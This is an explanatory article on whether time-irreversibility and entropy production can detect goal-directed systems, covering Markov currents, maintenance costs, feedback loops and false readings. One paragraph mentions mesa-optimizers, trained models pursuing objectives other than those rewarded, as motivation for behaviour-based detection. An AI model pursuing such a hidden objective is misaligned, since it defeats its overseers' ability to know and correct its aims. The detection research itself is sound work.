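# Time-irreversibility and entropy production as detectors of goal-directed systems

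## What do irreversibility, entropy production and goal-directedness mean?

A process is time-irreversible if a recording of it looks statistically different when played backwards. Physicists measure this difference as entropy production, which in some cases also gives the heat that a system releases into its surroundings. A system is goal-directed to the degree that a tendency to bring about some outcome, even when conditions change, explains its behaviour. Systems that hold a state against disturbance, as a mammal's body does with its temperature, can have both properties. Holding a state generally takes energy, and a steady use of energy can make the system's behaviour time-irreversible. A measure of irreversibility might therefore identify goal-directed systems from a record of their behaviour, although most of the physics behind it concerns irreversibility rather than goals.

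### A film played backwards

*What exactly is 'active matter'?* (te Vrugt, Liebchen and Cates, 2025) compares a film of Brownian particles, small grains jostled by the molecules of a liquid, with a film of people walking down a street. Once the grains have reached equilibrium, a viewer cannot tell which way their film is running, because every movement in it is as likely as the same movement in reverse. The street film, reversed, shows a crowd walking backwards, which is possible but rare. The difference between forward and reverse is even greater for a glass that falls and smashes, the textbook example that opens *Entropy production and Kullback-Leibler divergence between stationary trajectories of discrete systems* (Roldán and Parrondo, 2012). Newton's laws allow the splinters to fly back together, but nobody will ever see it happen.

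Measuring irreversibility means comparing the probability of a sequence of events with the probability of its reverse. A Markov chain is the simplest model that gives both. It describes a system that jumps at random among a list of states, with odds that depend only on its current state, not on how it got there. Each possible jump has a rate, which is the average number of times the system makes that jump per unit of time spent in the starting state. If the system can get from every state to every other, directly or through other states, the probabilities of the states settle at fixed values that don't depend on where it started (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues, 2025, *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*, a review). In this steady state, the system keeps jumping, but the share of time it spends in each state no longer changes.

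The flux J_ij is the number of jumps from state i to state j per unit time. It equals the steady-state probability of state i multiplied by the rate of jumps from i to j. The difference J_ij − J_ji is the probability current between the two states. Detailed balance is the condition that this current is zero for every pair of states, so that each transition is as frequent as its reverse. Physicists call a steady state with detailed balance an equilibrium, and one with nonzero currents a nonequilibrium steady state.

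A ring of three states shows the difference. Suppose forward jumps (A to B, B to C, C to A) have rate 2 and backward jumps have rate 1. By symmetry, the system spends a third of its time in each state. Between any two neighbours, it makes on average 2/3 of a forward jump and 1/3 of a backward jump per unit time, so a net current of 1/3 flows round the ring as long as the rates stay the same. If the forward and backward rates were equal, there would be no net current.

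It also vanishes if the rates stay at 2 and 1 but the link between C and A is removed. The system then spends 1/7 of its time in A, 2/7 in B and 4/7 in C. Jumps in opposite directions are equally frequent, at 2/7 per unit time each way between A and B and 4/7 each way between B and C. So biased rates make a Markov chain irreversible only if they push it around a loop.

### From currents to bits

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory, turns the comparison into a number. For two probability distributions P and Q it is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Statistical irreversibility is the divergence between the trajectories that a system produces and the same trajectories reversed, per unit of time:

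Σ = lim (t → ∞) of (1/t) × D_KL[ P(trajectory) ‖ P(reversed trajectory) ]

Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. For a Markov chain the expression reduces to a sum over pairs of states, known as the Schnakenberg formula:

Σ = sum over pairs of (J_ij − J_ji) × log(J_ij / J_ji)

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and the sum is zero exactly when detailed balance holds. In the ring, each of the three pairs contributes (2/3 − 1/3) × log2(2) = 1/3 bit per unit time, for a total of 1 bit per unit time. If the rates in both directions were equal, the total would be zero because log2(1) = 0.

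Counting jumps gives the same figure. A forward jump is twice as likely as its reverse, so seeing one adds 1 bit of evidence that the film is running forwards, and seeing a backward jump removes 1 bit. On average the system makes two forward jumps and one backward jump per unit time, a net gain of 1 bit. Roldán and Parrondo use the statistical result that the chance of mistaking one process for the other shrinks exponentially with the length of the record, at a rate set by the divergence. For the ring, the chance of mistaking a reversed film for a forward one eventually halves with each further unit of time. *Entropy production in exactly solvable systems* (2020) describes the steady-state rate of entropy production as inversely proportional to the minimum time a viewer needs to decide which way time runs.

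According to the fluctuation theorem, over a long time a system is e^s times as likely to produce entropy s (in units of Boltzmann's constant) as to lose the same amount. In the ring, ten net steps forwards are 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as ten net steps backwards.

### What the observer records

These figures are for an observer who records every state. An observer who cannot tell B from C sees the system switch only between A and "not A". It must switch as often in one direction as in the other, so the reversed record is statistically identical to the original. The measured irreversibility drops from 1 bit to zero, even though the ring turns exactly as before.

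Coarse-graining means describing a system by fewer variables or states than it has. It can hide irreversibility but cannot add any, as Lucente, Baldovin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conceptual and practical approaches for investigating irreversible processes*. Te Vrugt and colleagues make the same point with a video too blurry to show which way the walkers are facing. A detector value reliably above zero is therefore evidence of an irreversible process, but a value of zero may mean only that the observer recorded the wrong things.

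The observer also has to decide what counts as the reverse. Positions appear in the opposite order, but Lucente and colleagues point out that momenta must also change sign, since a ball that rolls left in the film rolls right in the reversed one. Without the sign change, a frictionless pendulum recorded by position and velocity would look irreversible, because it passes through its combinations of the two in only one order. The choice is less clear for other variables, such as the direction a walker faces. Te Vrugt and colleagues note that the reversed film of the street no longer looks odd if the reversal also turns the walkers to face the way they are now moving. They call the choice "to some extent" subjective, and for self-propelled particles moving freely it determines whether the entropy production is zero or positive.

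### Statistical and physical entropy production

Physical entropy production is the total entropy generated in a system and its surroundings. At steady state and a fixed temperature, it equals the heat the system releases divided by that temperature. Roldán and Parrondo's main result is that physical entropy production is at least Boltzmann's constant times the statistical irreversibility in nats. The statistical irreversibility depends only on the data, not on the mechanism that produced them.

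The two sides are equal when the recorded variables completely determine the dissipation. If the ring were a molecule pushed round by a constant force at room temperature, and the record were complete, each forward jump would dissipate about 3 × 10^-21 joules. If a person instead moved a counter round a board with the same odds, the record would show the same 1 bit per unit time, but nobody could work out from it how much energy the person was using.

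Fu, Dobson and colleagues (2026), in *In-vivo entropy production of A. subaru*, compared a car's actual power use with the minimum implied by the statistical irreversibility of its behaviour. The paper is dated 1 April and treats the car as a model organism, but it uses real data, the speed and engine revolutions of a Subaru recorded over 324 minutes. The irreversibility in these data is roughly 0.5 bits per second, which implies a power use of at least 2 × 10^-21 watts. The car burns fuel at about 70,000 watts, some 25 orders of magnitude above that bound. They cite gaps of 8 orders of magnitude for neurons and 4 for auditory hair cells.

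At such distances, Fu and colleagues argue, any correlation between the statistic and energy use is probably a coincidence, so anyone who uses the statistic needs an independent reason to. They would ask whether the recorded variables capture what the system is for. A car's drivetrain exists largely to push air out of the way, and it does not do this better or worse when the trace of engine speed is more irreversible. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues similarly conclude that irreversibility in brain recordings no longer represents heat or energy and that its presence alone is uninformative, although its level varies between conditions. Many papers still call the statistic an "entropy production rate", so readers have to check whether each reported value is the statistic or a measure of energy use.

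### Steady currents and one-off changes

As rates, irreversibility and entropy production describe ongoing processes. A drop of ink spreads through still water and does not re-form, but once it has spread, the mixture shows no direction of time. Lucente and colleagues call this transient nonequilibrium and contrast it with persistent nonequilibrium, such as the electric current that an applied field maintains in a wire.

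Whether the spreading ink shows an arrow of time depends on the number of particles. In one simulation, a single run with 8 ink particles shows no clear tendency towards an end state, while a run with 25,000 shows it plainly. Σ is an average over an ever longer record, so a one-off change adds nothing to it. But actual records are short, and one made while the ink is still spreading will look irreversible even though nothing maintains a current.

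### Four kinds of system

A detector of goal-directed systems would have to distinguish at least four kinds of behaviour. In the table, the examples of the marble and the regulation of blood water come from Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, and the water slide comes from te Vrugt and colleagues.

| Kind | Example | After a disturbance | Currents at steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Ink spreading through water | Nothing restores the earlier state | None |
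| Passively stable | A marble at the bottom of a bowl | The marble rolls back and friction stops it | None |
| Driven without purpose | A water slide with a pump that returns the water to the top | The pump runs on regardless | Yes |
| Actively maintained | Kidneys and muscles that keep the water content of blood near 90% | The organs change their rates to correct the error | Yes, though a given recording may miss them |

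Even a perfect measurement of irreversibility sorts systems by the last column. It could distinguish the kidneys from the marble, but it gives no obvious way to distinguish the kidneys from the water slide, because the slide's reversal (water flowing uphill by itself and then being pumped down) is just as improbable as any reversal of a living process.

Some systems fit the scheme badly. A supercooled liquid below its glass transition holds a state that is neither in equilibrium nor at an energy minimum, even with no energy coming in, because its particles are packed too tightly to reach their places in a crystal.

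Where the energy enters is not a reliable way to separate systems like the water slide from systems like the kidneys. Te Vrugt and colleagues sort nonequilibrium systems partly by this criterion. A sheared fluid is driven, because it takes in energy at its boundaries, while a swimming bacterium is active, because it draws on nutrients it has consumed. They acknowledge that the line is not always sharp. Grains on a vibrating plate count as active if the model contains only the grains, and as driven if it includes the plate. An internal supply of energy also doesn't prove that a system has a goal, as the Subaru shows.

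### Why maintenance is not yet a goal

Bedau examines a philosophical tradition that grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. It takes goal-directed systems to be roughly those that tend to maintain a state against perturbation. Its two signs of goal-directedness are persistence, the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to reach the same end from different starting points. The body's regulation of water in the blood has both. So does a marble in a bowl, which rolls back from any side, but almost nobody would say that a marble has a goal.

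Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem and considers several repairs, most of them based on the philosopher Ernest Nagel's idea that a goal-directed system involves several independent variables. Each repair either admits a system that isn't goal-directed or excludes one that is. Requiring two independent variables excludes the marble but admits a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes that pendulum but admits one with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum with the magnet, but also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds separately to the blood.

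Another way to repair the definition is to require that a system use energy to maintain its goal state. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) interprets a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor". An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which a system returns from many starting points. A marble's resting state is also an attractor, but it is at equilibrium, so the marble needs no energy to stay there. Requiring active maintenance therefore excludes the marble, the most stubborn counterexample philosophers faced, while keeping the behaviour they took as the sign of a goal. Entropy production could in principle detect this difference because it depends on whether the system is out of equilibrium, and this is the best reason to take the measure seriously as a detector of goal-directedness.

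It does not make the two ideas the same. The three-state ring is a counterexample. After a disturbance, its probabilities return to a third each, with a current flowing throughout, but the ring has no goal. Conversely, a homing torpedo, an example from *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020), is generally considered goal-directed, but it makes a single run and maintains no steady state. A recording of that run has a direction in time in much the same way as a recording of the spreading ink.

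Bedau would go further and deny that any physical quantity can determine whether a system is goal-directed, because he thinks the whole approach fails by trying to leave values out. If he is right, irreversibility could at most narrow the field of candidates. Lee and McShea set aside the question of definition and treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measure persistence by how much more movement is biased towards the goal than chance would produce, and plasticity by how much longer the path is than a direct one. They add that neither measure is enough by itself to determine whether a system is goal-directed, and both require the investigator to know beforehand where the goal is.

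We may not know what objective an AI system pursues. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) links the need for a definition of agency to mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that pursue their own objective, possibly different from the one their training rewarded. A test built around a guessed objective could miss a model that pursues another one, whereas measuring irreversibility requires only a record of the system's behavior.

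## Why would holding a state leave a mark on the arrow of time?

Without outside interference, a system in contact with its surroundings relaxes to equilibrium, where a record of its behavior looks the same run forward or backward. Keeping it away from equilibrium means undoing this relaxation as fast as it happens, which takes energy. In *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state*, Horowitz, Zhou and England (2017) calculated the minimum power this requires. Their result is the best physical reason to expect active maintenance to produce entropy, because it holds for a wide range of mechanisms. It concerns physical entropy production, and its "target" is any probability distribution a physicist chooses to specify, whether or not anything has it as a goal.

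At the concentrations found in a cell, proteins at equilibrium would misfold and clump together irreversibly. Cells prevent this with chaperones, molecules that run on ATP, the cell's chemical fuel. Physicists already knew the minimum energy needed to bring a system into an unlikely state once. Motivated by the protein example, Horowitz and colleagues asked how much energy per unit time it takes to keep the system there.

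### The floor and its derivation

Suppose a system jumps among a set of states and, left alone, settles into an equilibrium with probabilities p^eq. A controller adds jumps between the same states, powered by fuel or a second heat source, that bring the system to a steady state with the target probabilities p*. The system's own jumps continue at their old rates.

The physical entropy production is then a sum of terms like those in the Schnakenberg formula, one for each link between two states. A natural link and a controller's link count separately even if they join the same two states, because their jumps have different effects on the surroundings. No term can be negative, so removing the controller's links can only lower the sum. What remains is a floor that doesn't depend on how the controller works:

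S_min = sum over pairs of (p*_i R_ij − p*_j R_ji) × ln(p*_i R_ij / p*_j R_ji)

Here R_ij is the undriven rate of jumps from i to j, and the result is in nats per unit time.

Detailed balance makes the floor easier to interpret. Let F_ij be the frequency of jumps from i to j at equilibrium, which is the same as from j to i, and let x_i = p*_i / p^eq_i be the ratio of the target probability to the equilibrium one. Then:

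S_min = sum over pairs of F_ij × (x_i − x_j) × (ln x_i − ln x_j)

The first factor measures how fast the undriven system moves between states, and the other two measure how far the target is from equilibrium. If the target is the equilibrium, every x is 1 and the floor is zero.

The floor also equals the rate at which the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the system's distribution from equilibrium would start to fall if the controller stopped. The controller must continually offset this fall. *Generalized free energy and excess entropy production for active systems* (Kolchinsky, Dechant and colleagues, 2024) explains that in a passive system relaxing freely, the fall accounts for all of the physical entropy production. The paper also separates "excess" entropy production, which accompanies change, from "housekeeping" entropy production, which continues at steady state. Holding a state involves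 only housekeeping entropy production, but so does running the pump on a water slide, so housekeeping entropy production alone does not show that a system is goal-directed.

### A two-state example

Suppose a protein has a clumped state A, with equilibrium probability 0.9, and a working state B, with probability 0.1. It jumps from B to A at rate 0.9 and from A to B at rate 0.1, so at equilibrium it makes 0.09 jumps per unit time in each direction.

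Now let a controller hold the two probabilities at 0.5 each. The natural jumps from B to A rise to 0.45 per unit time, while those from A to B fall to 0.05. The net loss from B is 0.4, the logarithm of the ratio is ln 9, or about 2.20, and the floor is 0.4 × 2.20 = 0.88 nats per unit time. If the unit of time is a second, this comes to about 4 × 10^-21 watts at room temperature. Other targets give other floors:

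| Target probability of B | Natural jumps B to A | Natural jumps A to B | Floor (nats per unit time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (equilibrium) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 3.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.001 | 6.05 |

If both natural rates were ten times faster, every floor would be ten times higher. Greater purity also raises the floor, but only logarithmically. Cutting the time in A from 1% to 0.1% adds about 2.1 nats per unit time, and so does each further tenfold cut. Horowitz and colleagues found the same logarithmic growth in randomly generated systems with six states.

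Only a fast controller gets close to the floor. To hold the protein at 0.5, the controller has to make a net 0.4 jumps per unit time from A to B. With rates of 1 from A to B and 0.2 back, its link produces another 0.64 nats of entropy per unit time, for a total of 1.52. With rates of 100.8 and 100, its link produces only 0.003 nats per unit time, because jumps in the two directions are almost equally frequent.

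The minimum power needed to hold a state can be substantial for a cell. Horowitz and colleagues considered a small protein that a cell confines to a cube one micrometre wide, with no membrane around it and nothing to attract it there. They estimated that this takes at least roughly 100 ATP molecules per second for each protein, which is 1 to 100 times the heat that a growing microbe releases per protein. A cell might avoid this energy use through phase separation, in which proteins gather into droplets much as oil does in water. The proteins would be in nearly the same place, but at equilibrium, so keeping them there would take no power.

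### What "ancillary" permits

The floor applies only when the controller leaves the system's own energies and jump rates unchanged. A controller that could change the energies could make the target the new equilibrium, and the system would then stay there without further entropy production, like a marble in a bowl. Horowitz and England (2017), in *Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution*, therefore consider ancillary control, an added mechanism that meets this restriction. They note that cells often work this way, by coupling molecules with fixed free energies to reactions that consume fuel.

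Ancillary control can add new states, such as an intermediate stage in a catalysed reaction, as well as extra jumps between existing states. When it adds states, the floor is proportional to the share of time the system spends in its original states. Horowitz and England hold that share fixed, because otherwise a controller could make the floor negligible by keeping the system in the new states most of the time.

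In a chemical mixture, a controller may also add reactions that break a conservation law. Suppose molecules of two types turn into each other, and the controller lets one type enter and leave the container. The controller can then change the total number of molecules, in principle without producing entropy. Only a departure from the equilibrium mixture for a given total adds to the minimum entropy production.

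The last option is feedback from a separate device that responds to the system's state. Horowitz and England derive the same floor for this case, assuming that the device doesn't change the system's jump rates and never jumps at the same time as the system. Taken literally, these conditions mean that a classical device would have no effect, and the system would relax to equilibrium as before. Useful feedback must either change the system's rates or add movements of its own.

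Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) show in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* that, when a controller adds movements, information must flow from the system to the control action at least as fast as the system's Shannon entropy would start to rise if control stopped. Shannon entropy measures how spread out the system's distribution is. In one of their examples, a bit flips at random at rate 1 from either state. Keeping it in state 0 for 70% of the time takes at least 0.4 × ln(7/3), or about 0.34, nats of information per unit time. The energy floor gives the same number here because the bit's equilibrium is an even split. If the control action depends only on the controller's internal state, the controller must also release at least a corresponding amount of heat.

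For the protein, the information bound is zero, because an even split between A and B is the most disordered distribution two states can have, but the energy floor is still 0.88 nats. A source of very fast random flips would hold the protein almost exactly at this even split without measuring anything, so the energy floor applies to some held states that involve neither sensing nor feedback.

### A particle that steers towards a target

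Cocconi, Mahault and Piro (2026), in *Nonequilibrium energetics of sensing and actuation by a smart active particle*, model a system that uses feedback and separate the energy used for steering from its other energy use. Their particle moves across a plane at constant speed. Its noisy internal sensor turns towards a target, and its heading turns towards the sensor's reading. This is a minimal model of a microbe that follows a chemical gradient or a light source.

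They divide the entropy production rate, the physical quantity under the model's thermodynamic interpretation, into three parts:

- Propulsion produces entropy at a rate exactly equal to the Péclet number, which grows with the square of the particle's speed. Where the particle is heading makes no difference.
- Actuation, the turning of the heading towards the sensor's reading, has two components. One arises because the reading fluctuates and the heading keeps following it. This component remains even if the preferred direction is the same everywhere, so that there is no target to gather around. The other arises only when the preferred direction varies from place to place, and it is positive when the particle gathers where those directions converge. This is the component that reflects steering towards a target.
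- Sensing produces entropy because the direction of the target changes as the particle moves. When the sensor is fast, this cost equals the rate at which information flows into the sensor.

The entropy production tied to the target can be tiny. Cocconi and colleagues use a Péclet number of 10 in their point-target example. At that value, with an effective steering strength of 0.1 relative to the random turning of the heading, propulsion produces 10 nats of entropy in the time the particle takes to lose its direction through random turning. By their weak-steering formulas, the combination of sensing and actuation that produces the least entropy adds about 0.13 nats, of which less than 0.01 is tied to the target. This keeps the particle within about 30 times the distance it travels before losing its direction. At a steering strength of 0.5, near the limit of the approximation, the typical distance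 falls to about 6 times that length, and sensing and actuation together produce about 0.7 nats, still far less than propulsion. The target-related component matters more as the particle stays closer, and eventually becomes comparable to the other component of actuation.

A precise sensor can add more to entropy production than everything else. For a single-point target, the sensing term in their formula is about 44 nats when the variance of the sensor's error is 0.01, even as the steering strength tends to zero. This particle would have a very high entropy production rate while barely steering.

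Within one design, though, entropy production rises as the system stays closer to its target. When steering is weak and the system produces as little entropy as possible for its accuracy, halving the typical distance from the target roughly doubles the entropy produced by sensing and actuation. In an earlier model with no explicit sensor, from *Dissipation-accuracy tradeoffs in autonomous control of smart active matter* (2024), halving the distance roughly quadruples the extra entropy production. It is therefore more promising to compare one system under weaker and stronger control than to compare the totals of different systems, where propulsion or sensing may account for most of the difference.

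### From a cost to a detector

The derivation gives a lower bound on physical entropy production for a system that ancillary control holds away from equilibrium. A detector would need the converse, that a system with high entropy production is holding a state, which doesn't follow. *Thermodynamic cost of locally maintaining a steady state* (Gopalakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a trapped particle in contact with two heat baths at different temperatures. If one bath is twice as hot as the other and both couple to the particle equally, the particle moves just as it would with a single bath at an intermediate temperature. But heat flows through it continuously, producing 0.25 nats of entropy per unit time in the model's units. This entropy production is unnecessary for the motion, since the single bath would produce none.

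A low rate would be more informative, because a system that produces less entropy than the floor cannot be holding the state by ancillary control. But calculating the floor requires the rates and equilibrium probabilities of the undriven system, which someone watching only the controlled system doesn't generally know. An incomplete record also sets no upper limit on physical entropy production. *Perspective* (2024), an article on irreversibility at coarse resolution, attributes this to parts of the system the observer may have missed.

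The entropy production may not show in the recorded variables. On balance, the protein falls from B to A by the natural route and returns by the controller's route, so a current flows around a loop. An observer who records only A and B counts equal numbers of jumps in each direction and measures a statistical irreversibility of zero, although the physical entropy production is at least 0.88 nats per unit time. To see the loop, the observer would have to record which route each jump took.

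Efficient feedback can make the arrow of time undetectable in the controlled variable, even when that variable has many states. Leighton and colleagues prove that, if the system's undriven movements don't depend on its state, the controller that needs the least information reproduces those movements statistically in reverse. For the bit, random flips occur 0.7 times per unit time from 0 to 1 and 0.3 times from 1 to 0. This controller adds 0.3 flips from 0 to 1 and 0.7 from 1 to 0, sometimes flipping a correct bit to the wrong state, so the total is 1 flip each way. It follows from their formula that the same cancellation occurs in systems with more states, so the controlled variable satisfies detailed balance exactly. An observer who recorded only that variable would find no statistical irreversibility, however tightly the controller held it.

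Gopalakrishnan describes a case in which even a complete recording of a system cannot be used to tell whether it produces entropy. Each site on a chain has a fluctuating value that decays towards zero, while noise adds to one site what it takes from its neighbour. The process satisfies detailed balance, so its statistical irreversibility is zero. The chain could be an equilibrium system whose energy involves interactions between distant sites, or it could have only local interactions, with a cold bath damping the values and a hot bath shuffling them between neighbours. In the second case, it must produce entropy. Both versions follow the same equation, so their recordings are statistically identical, but they respond differently to a small push. At equilibrium, a system's response can be predicted from the size of its natural fluctuations using the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which the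 version with two baths violates.

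## Can irreversibility tell a regulator from a system with no goal?

A detector gives a false positive if a system with no goal produces a high reading, and a false negative if a goal-directed system produces a reading of zero. A feedback loop with only two variables can show both failures, and its equations can be solved exactly. The figures for the loop are calculated from those equations, not measured.

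### A loop with two variables

Let x be how far the concentration of some chemical in a cell is above its usual level, and let u be the same for an inhibitor that the cell makes in response. Over a short time dt they change by:

dx = −(x + u) dt + noise of strength 1

du = −(u − x) dt + noise of strength D

When x rises, the inhibitor u rises after it and pushes x back down, which is negative feedback. Noise with diffusion coefficient D, which we call its strength, would by itself add 2D to a variable's variance per unit time. Without the inhibitor, x would still return to zero, and its variance would be 1. A useful regulator reduces the variance of x below 1.

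The irreversibility of the loop follows from a formula for any two variables with linear couplings:

dx1 = −(a11 x1 + a12 x2) dt + noise of strength D1

dx2 = −(a21 x1 + a22 x2) dt + noise of strength D2

If we treat each dt term as a force, the statistical irreversibility is the average of force times velocity for each variable, divided by the strength of its noise and summed over the two variables. The part of each force that depends on the variable itself contributes zero on average because the variances are constant at steady state, so only the couplings a12 and a21 contribute.

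Let Ω be the average of x1 dx2 per unit time, which is also the area that the point (x1, x2) sweeps out around the origin per unit time. The covariance of the two variables is constant too, so the average of x2 dx1 is −Ω. The sum becomes:

Σ = Ω × (a12/D1 − a21/D2)

Solving for the steady-state variances gives Ω = (a12 D2 − a21 D1) / (a11 + a22), and therefore:

Σ = (a12 D2 − a21 D1)² / (D1 D2 (a11 + a22))

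Di Terlizzi (2025) obtains an equivalent expression in *Force-free kinetic inference of entropy production*. For the chemical and its inhibitor, a12 is 1 and a21 is −1, so Σ = (D + 1)² / (2D) nats per unit time. Σ is the statistical irreversibility of a record of both variables. It is also the physical entropy production if the couplings are real forces and each noise comes from a heat bath whose temperature matches the noise's strength.

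The same steady-state equations give a variance of (3 + D)/4 for x and (1 + 3D)/4 for u. Without the loop, the variances would be 1 and D.

| Noise in u (D) | Irreversibility (nats per unit time) | Variance of x, relative to no loop | Variance of u, relative to no loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.0 | 0.753 | 25.75 |
| 0.1 | 6.05 | 0.775 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.05 | 3.25 | 0.775 |

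The loop reduces the variance of x by more than a fifth when D is 0.1. When D is 10, it more than triples the variance, because the inhibitor passes its own noise on to the chemical. The irreversibility is 6.05 nats per unit time in both cases. When D is 1, the loop does not change the variance of x, but the record's irreversibility is still 2 nats per unit time.

The rates are equal because, after a change of scale and one change of sign, the equations for D = 10 become those for D = 0.1 with x and u exchanged. The loop that is harmful to x is a good regulator of u, and the formula does not identify which of the two the system is supposed to regulate.

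The rate also does not measure how well the loop regulates. Reducing D from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the irreversibility by more than eight, but the variance of x hardly changes and can never fall below 0.75. Most of the increase occurs because u follows x more precisely, which makes a reversed record easier to recognize.

The rate does increase with coupling strength. Doubling both couplings quadruples it to 24.2 nats per unit time, whether D is 0.1 or 10. But the variance of x falls to 0.64 when D is 0.1 and rises to 4.6 when D is 10. So an experimenter who strengthens a regulator and sees the irreversibility rise learns that the loop is stronger, but still has to check whether the stronger loop reduces the variance of x.

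### What negative feedback guarantees

The formula does offer one result in the detector's favor. In negative feedback the two couplings have opposite signs, so a12 D2 and −a21 D1 have the same sign and cannot cancel. Whatever the noise strengths, the irreversibility of the pair is at least:

Σ_min = 4 |a12 a21| / (a11 + a22)

For the chemical and its inhibitor, this minimum is 2 nats per unit time, reached when D is 1. Couplings of the same sign have no such minimum, because they cancel whenever a12 D2 equals a21 D1, and the pair is then at equilibrium.

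If an observer records both variables and finds almost no irreversibility, any negative feedback between them must therefore be weak compared with the rates at which they relax. This conclusion applies only to goal-directed systems that work by such a feedback loop.

The loop's correlations clearly show the direction of time. When D is 1 and x is one unit above its usual level, u will on average be about 0.32 units above its own usual level 0.8 time units later. If u starts one unit high instead, x will on average be about 0.32 units low after the same delay. In the reversed film, high values of u come before high values of x, and high values of x come before low values of u, so the chemical appears to regulate the inhibitor.

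The guarantee does not hold if one of the variables has to change sign in the reversed record, as a velocity does. Lucente, Baldassarri and colleagues (2022), in *Inference in non-equilibrium systems from incomplete information*, discuss a passive system of this kind, in which one variable is the rate of change of the other. For example, when a ball rolling in a bowl is to the right of the centre, its velocity is pushed to the left, while a rightward velocity moves its position to the right. The two couplings therefore have opposite signs even though the ball is at equilibrium. It may be less clear whether a controller's internal signal should change sign.

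### High readings without a goal

When D = 1, the loop's equations also describe a particle in a bowl-shaped trap, where a sideways force keeps pushing it around the center. Here x and u are the particle's two horizontal coordinates. The particle regulates nothing, but its equations are the same as those of the chemical and its inhibitor, so neither recording x and u nor pushing on either variable could distinguish the two systems. Any difference in purpose would have to come from facts outside the model, such as how the system came about or what it is part of.

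Making the sideways force ten times stronger raises the irreversibility from 2 to 200 nats per unit time, but the variance of each coordinate stays at 1. *Entropy production for complex Langevin equations* (2017) reports similar growth in simulations at a single temperature, where the entropy flow increases with the square of the difference between the two couplings. In that model, unequal couplings produced far more entropy than a temperature difference did.

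A temperature difference is enough to make a system irreversible. The Brownian gyrator is a pair of variables with symmetric couplings, each in contact with its own heat bath. In one example from the 2022 paper by Lucente and colleagues, the baths are at temperatures 10 and 1, and the formula gives an irreversibility of about 1 nat per unit time. The pair circulates steadily around its average position without a feedback controller. According to *Entropy production in linear Langevin systems* (2015), two electrical circuits at different temperatures also produce entropy at steady state, even if only their mutual inductance connects them.

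Convection is a more familiar case. In a pan of water heated from below, warm water rises, cools at the surface and sinks again as long as the stove is on. A thunderstorm circulates moist air in a similar way. Both carry steady or long-lasting currents, so suitable recordings of them are irreversible. *Fluctuation Properties of Steady-State Langevin Systems* (2007) proposes measuring irreversibility in climate records, using the kind of linear model that researchers already fit to El Niño.

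Convection is a difficult counterexample because it also passes some tests philosophers have proposed for goals. If somebody stirs the pan, the pattern of rising and sinking water forms again, and it needs a constant supply of energy to persist. The pattern therefore fits Heylighen's description of a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, although few people would say the water is trying to circulate.

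One response is to accept that the storm counts as a regulator. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, argues that if a thing and its surroundings have a steady state they return to, the thing can be interpreted as if it were bringing both towards preferred states. This makes the storm's reading a correct detection, but it also makes the notion of regulation very broad. The condition does not mention energy use, so a marble in a bowl would seem to meet it too.

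Even a passively stable system can have high irreversibility if it is disturbed by sudden kicks. In a 2024 review, Lucente and colleagues consider a variable that relaxes towards zero but is kicked at random moments. Its record shows abrupt jumps followed by gradual returns, whereas the same record played backwards shows gradual departures from zero followed by abrupt returns. By their formula, if kicks and ordinary thermal noise contribute equally to the variance, the irreversibility is 1 nat per relaxation time. A ball in a bowl on a table that people keep bumping would behave like this. The irreversibility comes from the bumps, not from anything the ball or the bowl does to correct them.

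A positive reading is evidence for a goal only to the extent that goal-directed systems produce it more often than other systems. The detector is therefore most useful for telling goal-directed systems from passive ones, and is close to useless when the alternatives include storms, gyrators and cars.

### A regulator with a reading of zero

Now suppose the observer records the chemical but not the inhibitor. The measured irreversibility falls to exactly zero for every value of D, even at D = 0.01, where the full record has an irreversibility of 51 nats per unit time.

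The reason is a general property of Gaussian variables, whose values at any set of times jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. The mean and the covariances between pairs of times determine this distribution. At steady state, the covariance between two times depends only on how far apart they are, which doesn't change when the record is reversed. The reversed record therefore has the same distribution as the original. *Time to reach the maximum for a stationary stochastic process* (2022) gives this proof and applies it to a self-propelled particle in a bowl-shaped trap, whose position is reversible even though the particle continually uses energy.

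This argument does not apply to two variables, because the covariance of x now with u later can differ from that of u now with x later. A single variable has only its covariance with itself, which is the same in both directions of time.

In a 2022 paper, Lucente and colleagues showed that a system can be irreversible even when one of its variables looks the same forward and backward in time. They compared two pairs of variables, one at equilibrium and one with an irreversibility of 0.12 nats per unit time. The first variable has the same autocorrelation (its correlation with itself at a later time) in both pairs. They looked for an arrow of time in this variable with several tests, including its average path between two fixed values and its average path after reaching a value from above rather than below. Every result was symmetric. The first variable behaved differently in the two systems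 only when they perturbed it and measured its response.

*Multi-point distribution for Gaussian non-equilibrium non-Markovian observables* (Netz, 2023) extends the result to systems with memory, in which the forces depend on the past. An equilibrium system with a suitable memory can reproduce the exact statistics of any driven Gaussian variable, so no analysis of the variable's record can reveal the driving. This holds even if the rest of the system isn't Gaussian. Netz cites cancer cells, whose individual movements fit the Gaussian description very well. A crawling cell constantly uses energy, but a record of its motion along one axis would not show it.

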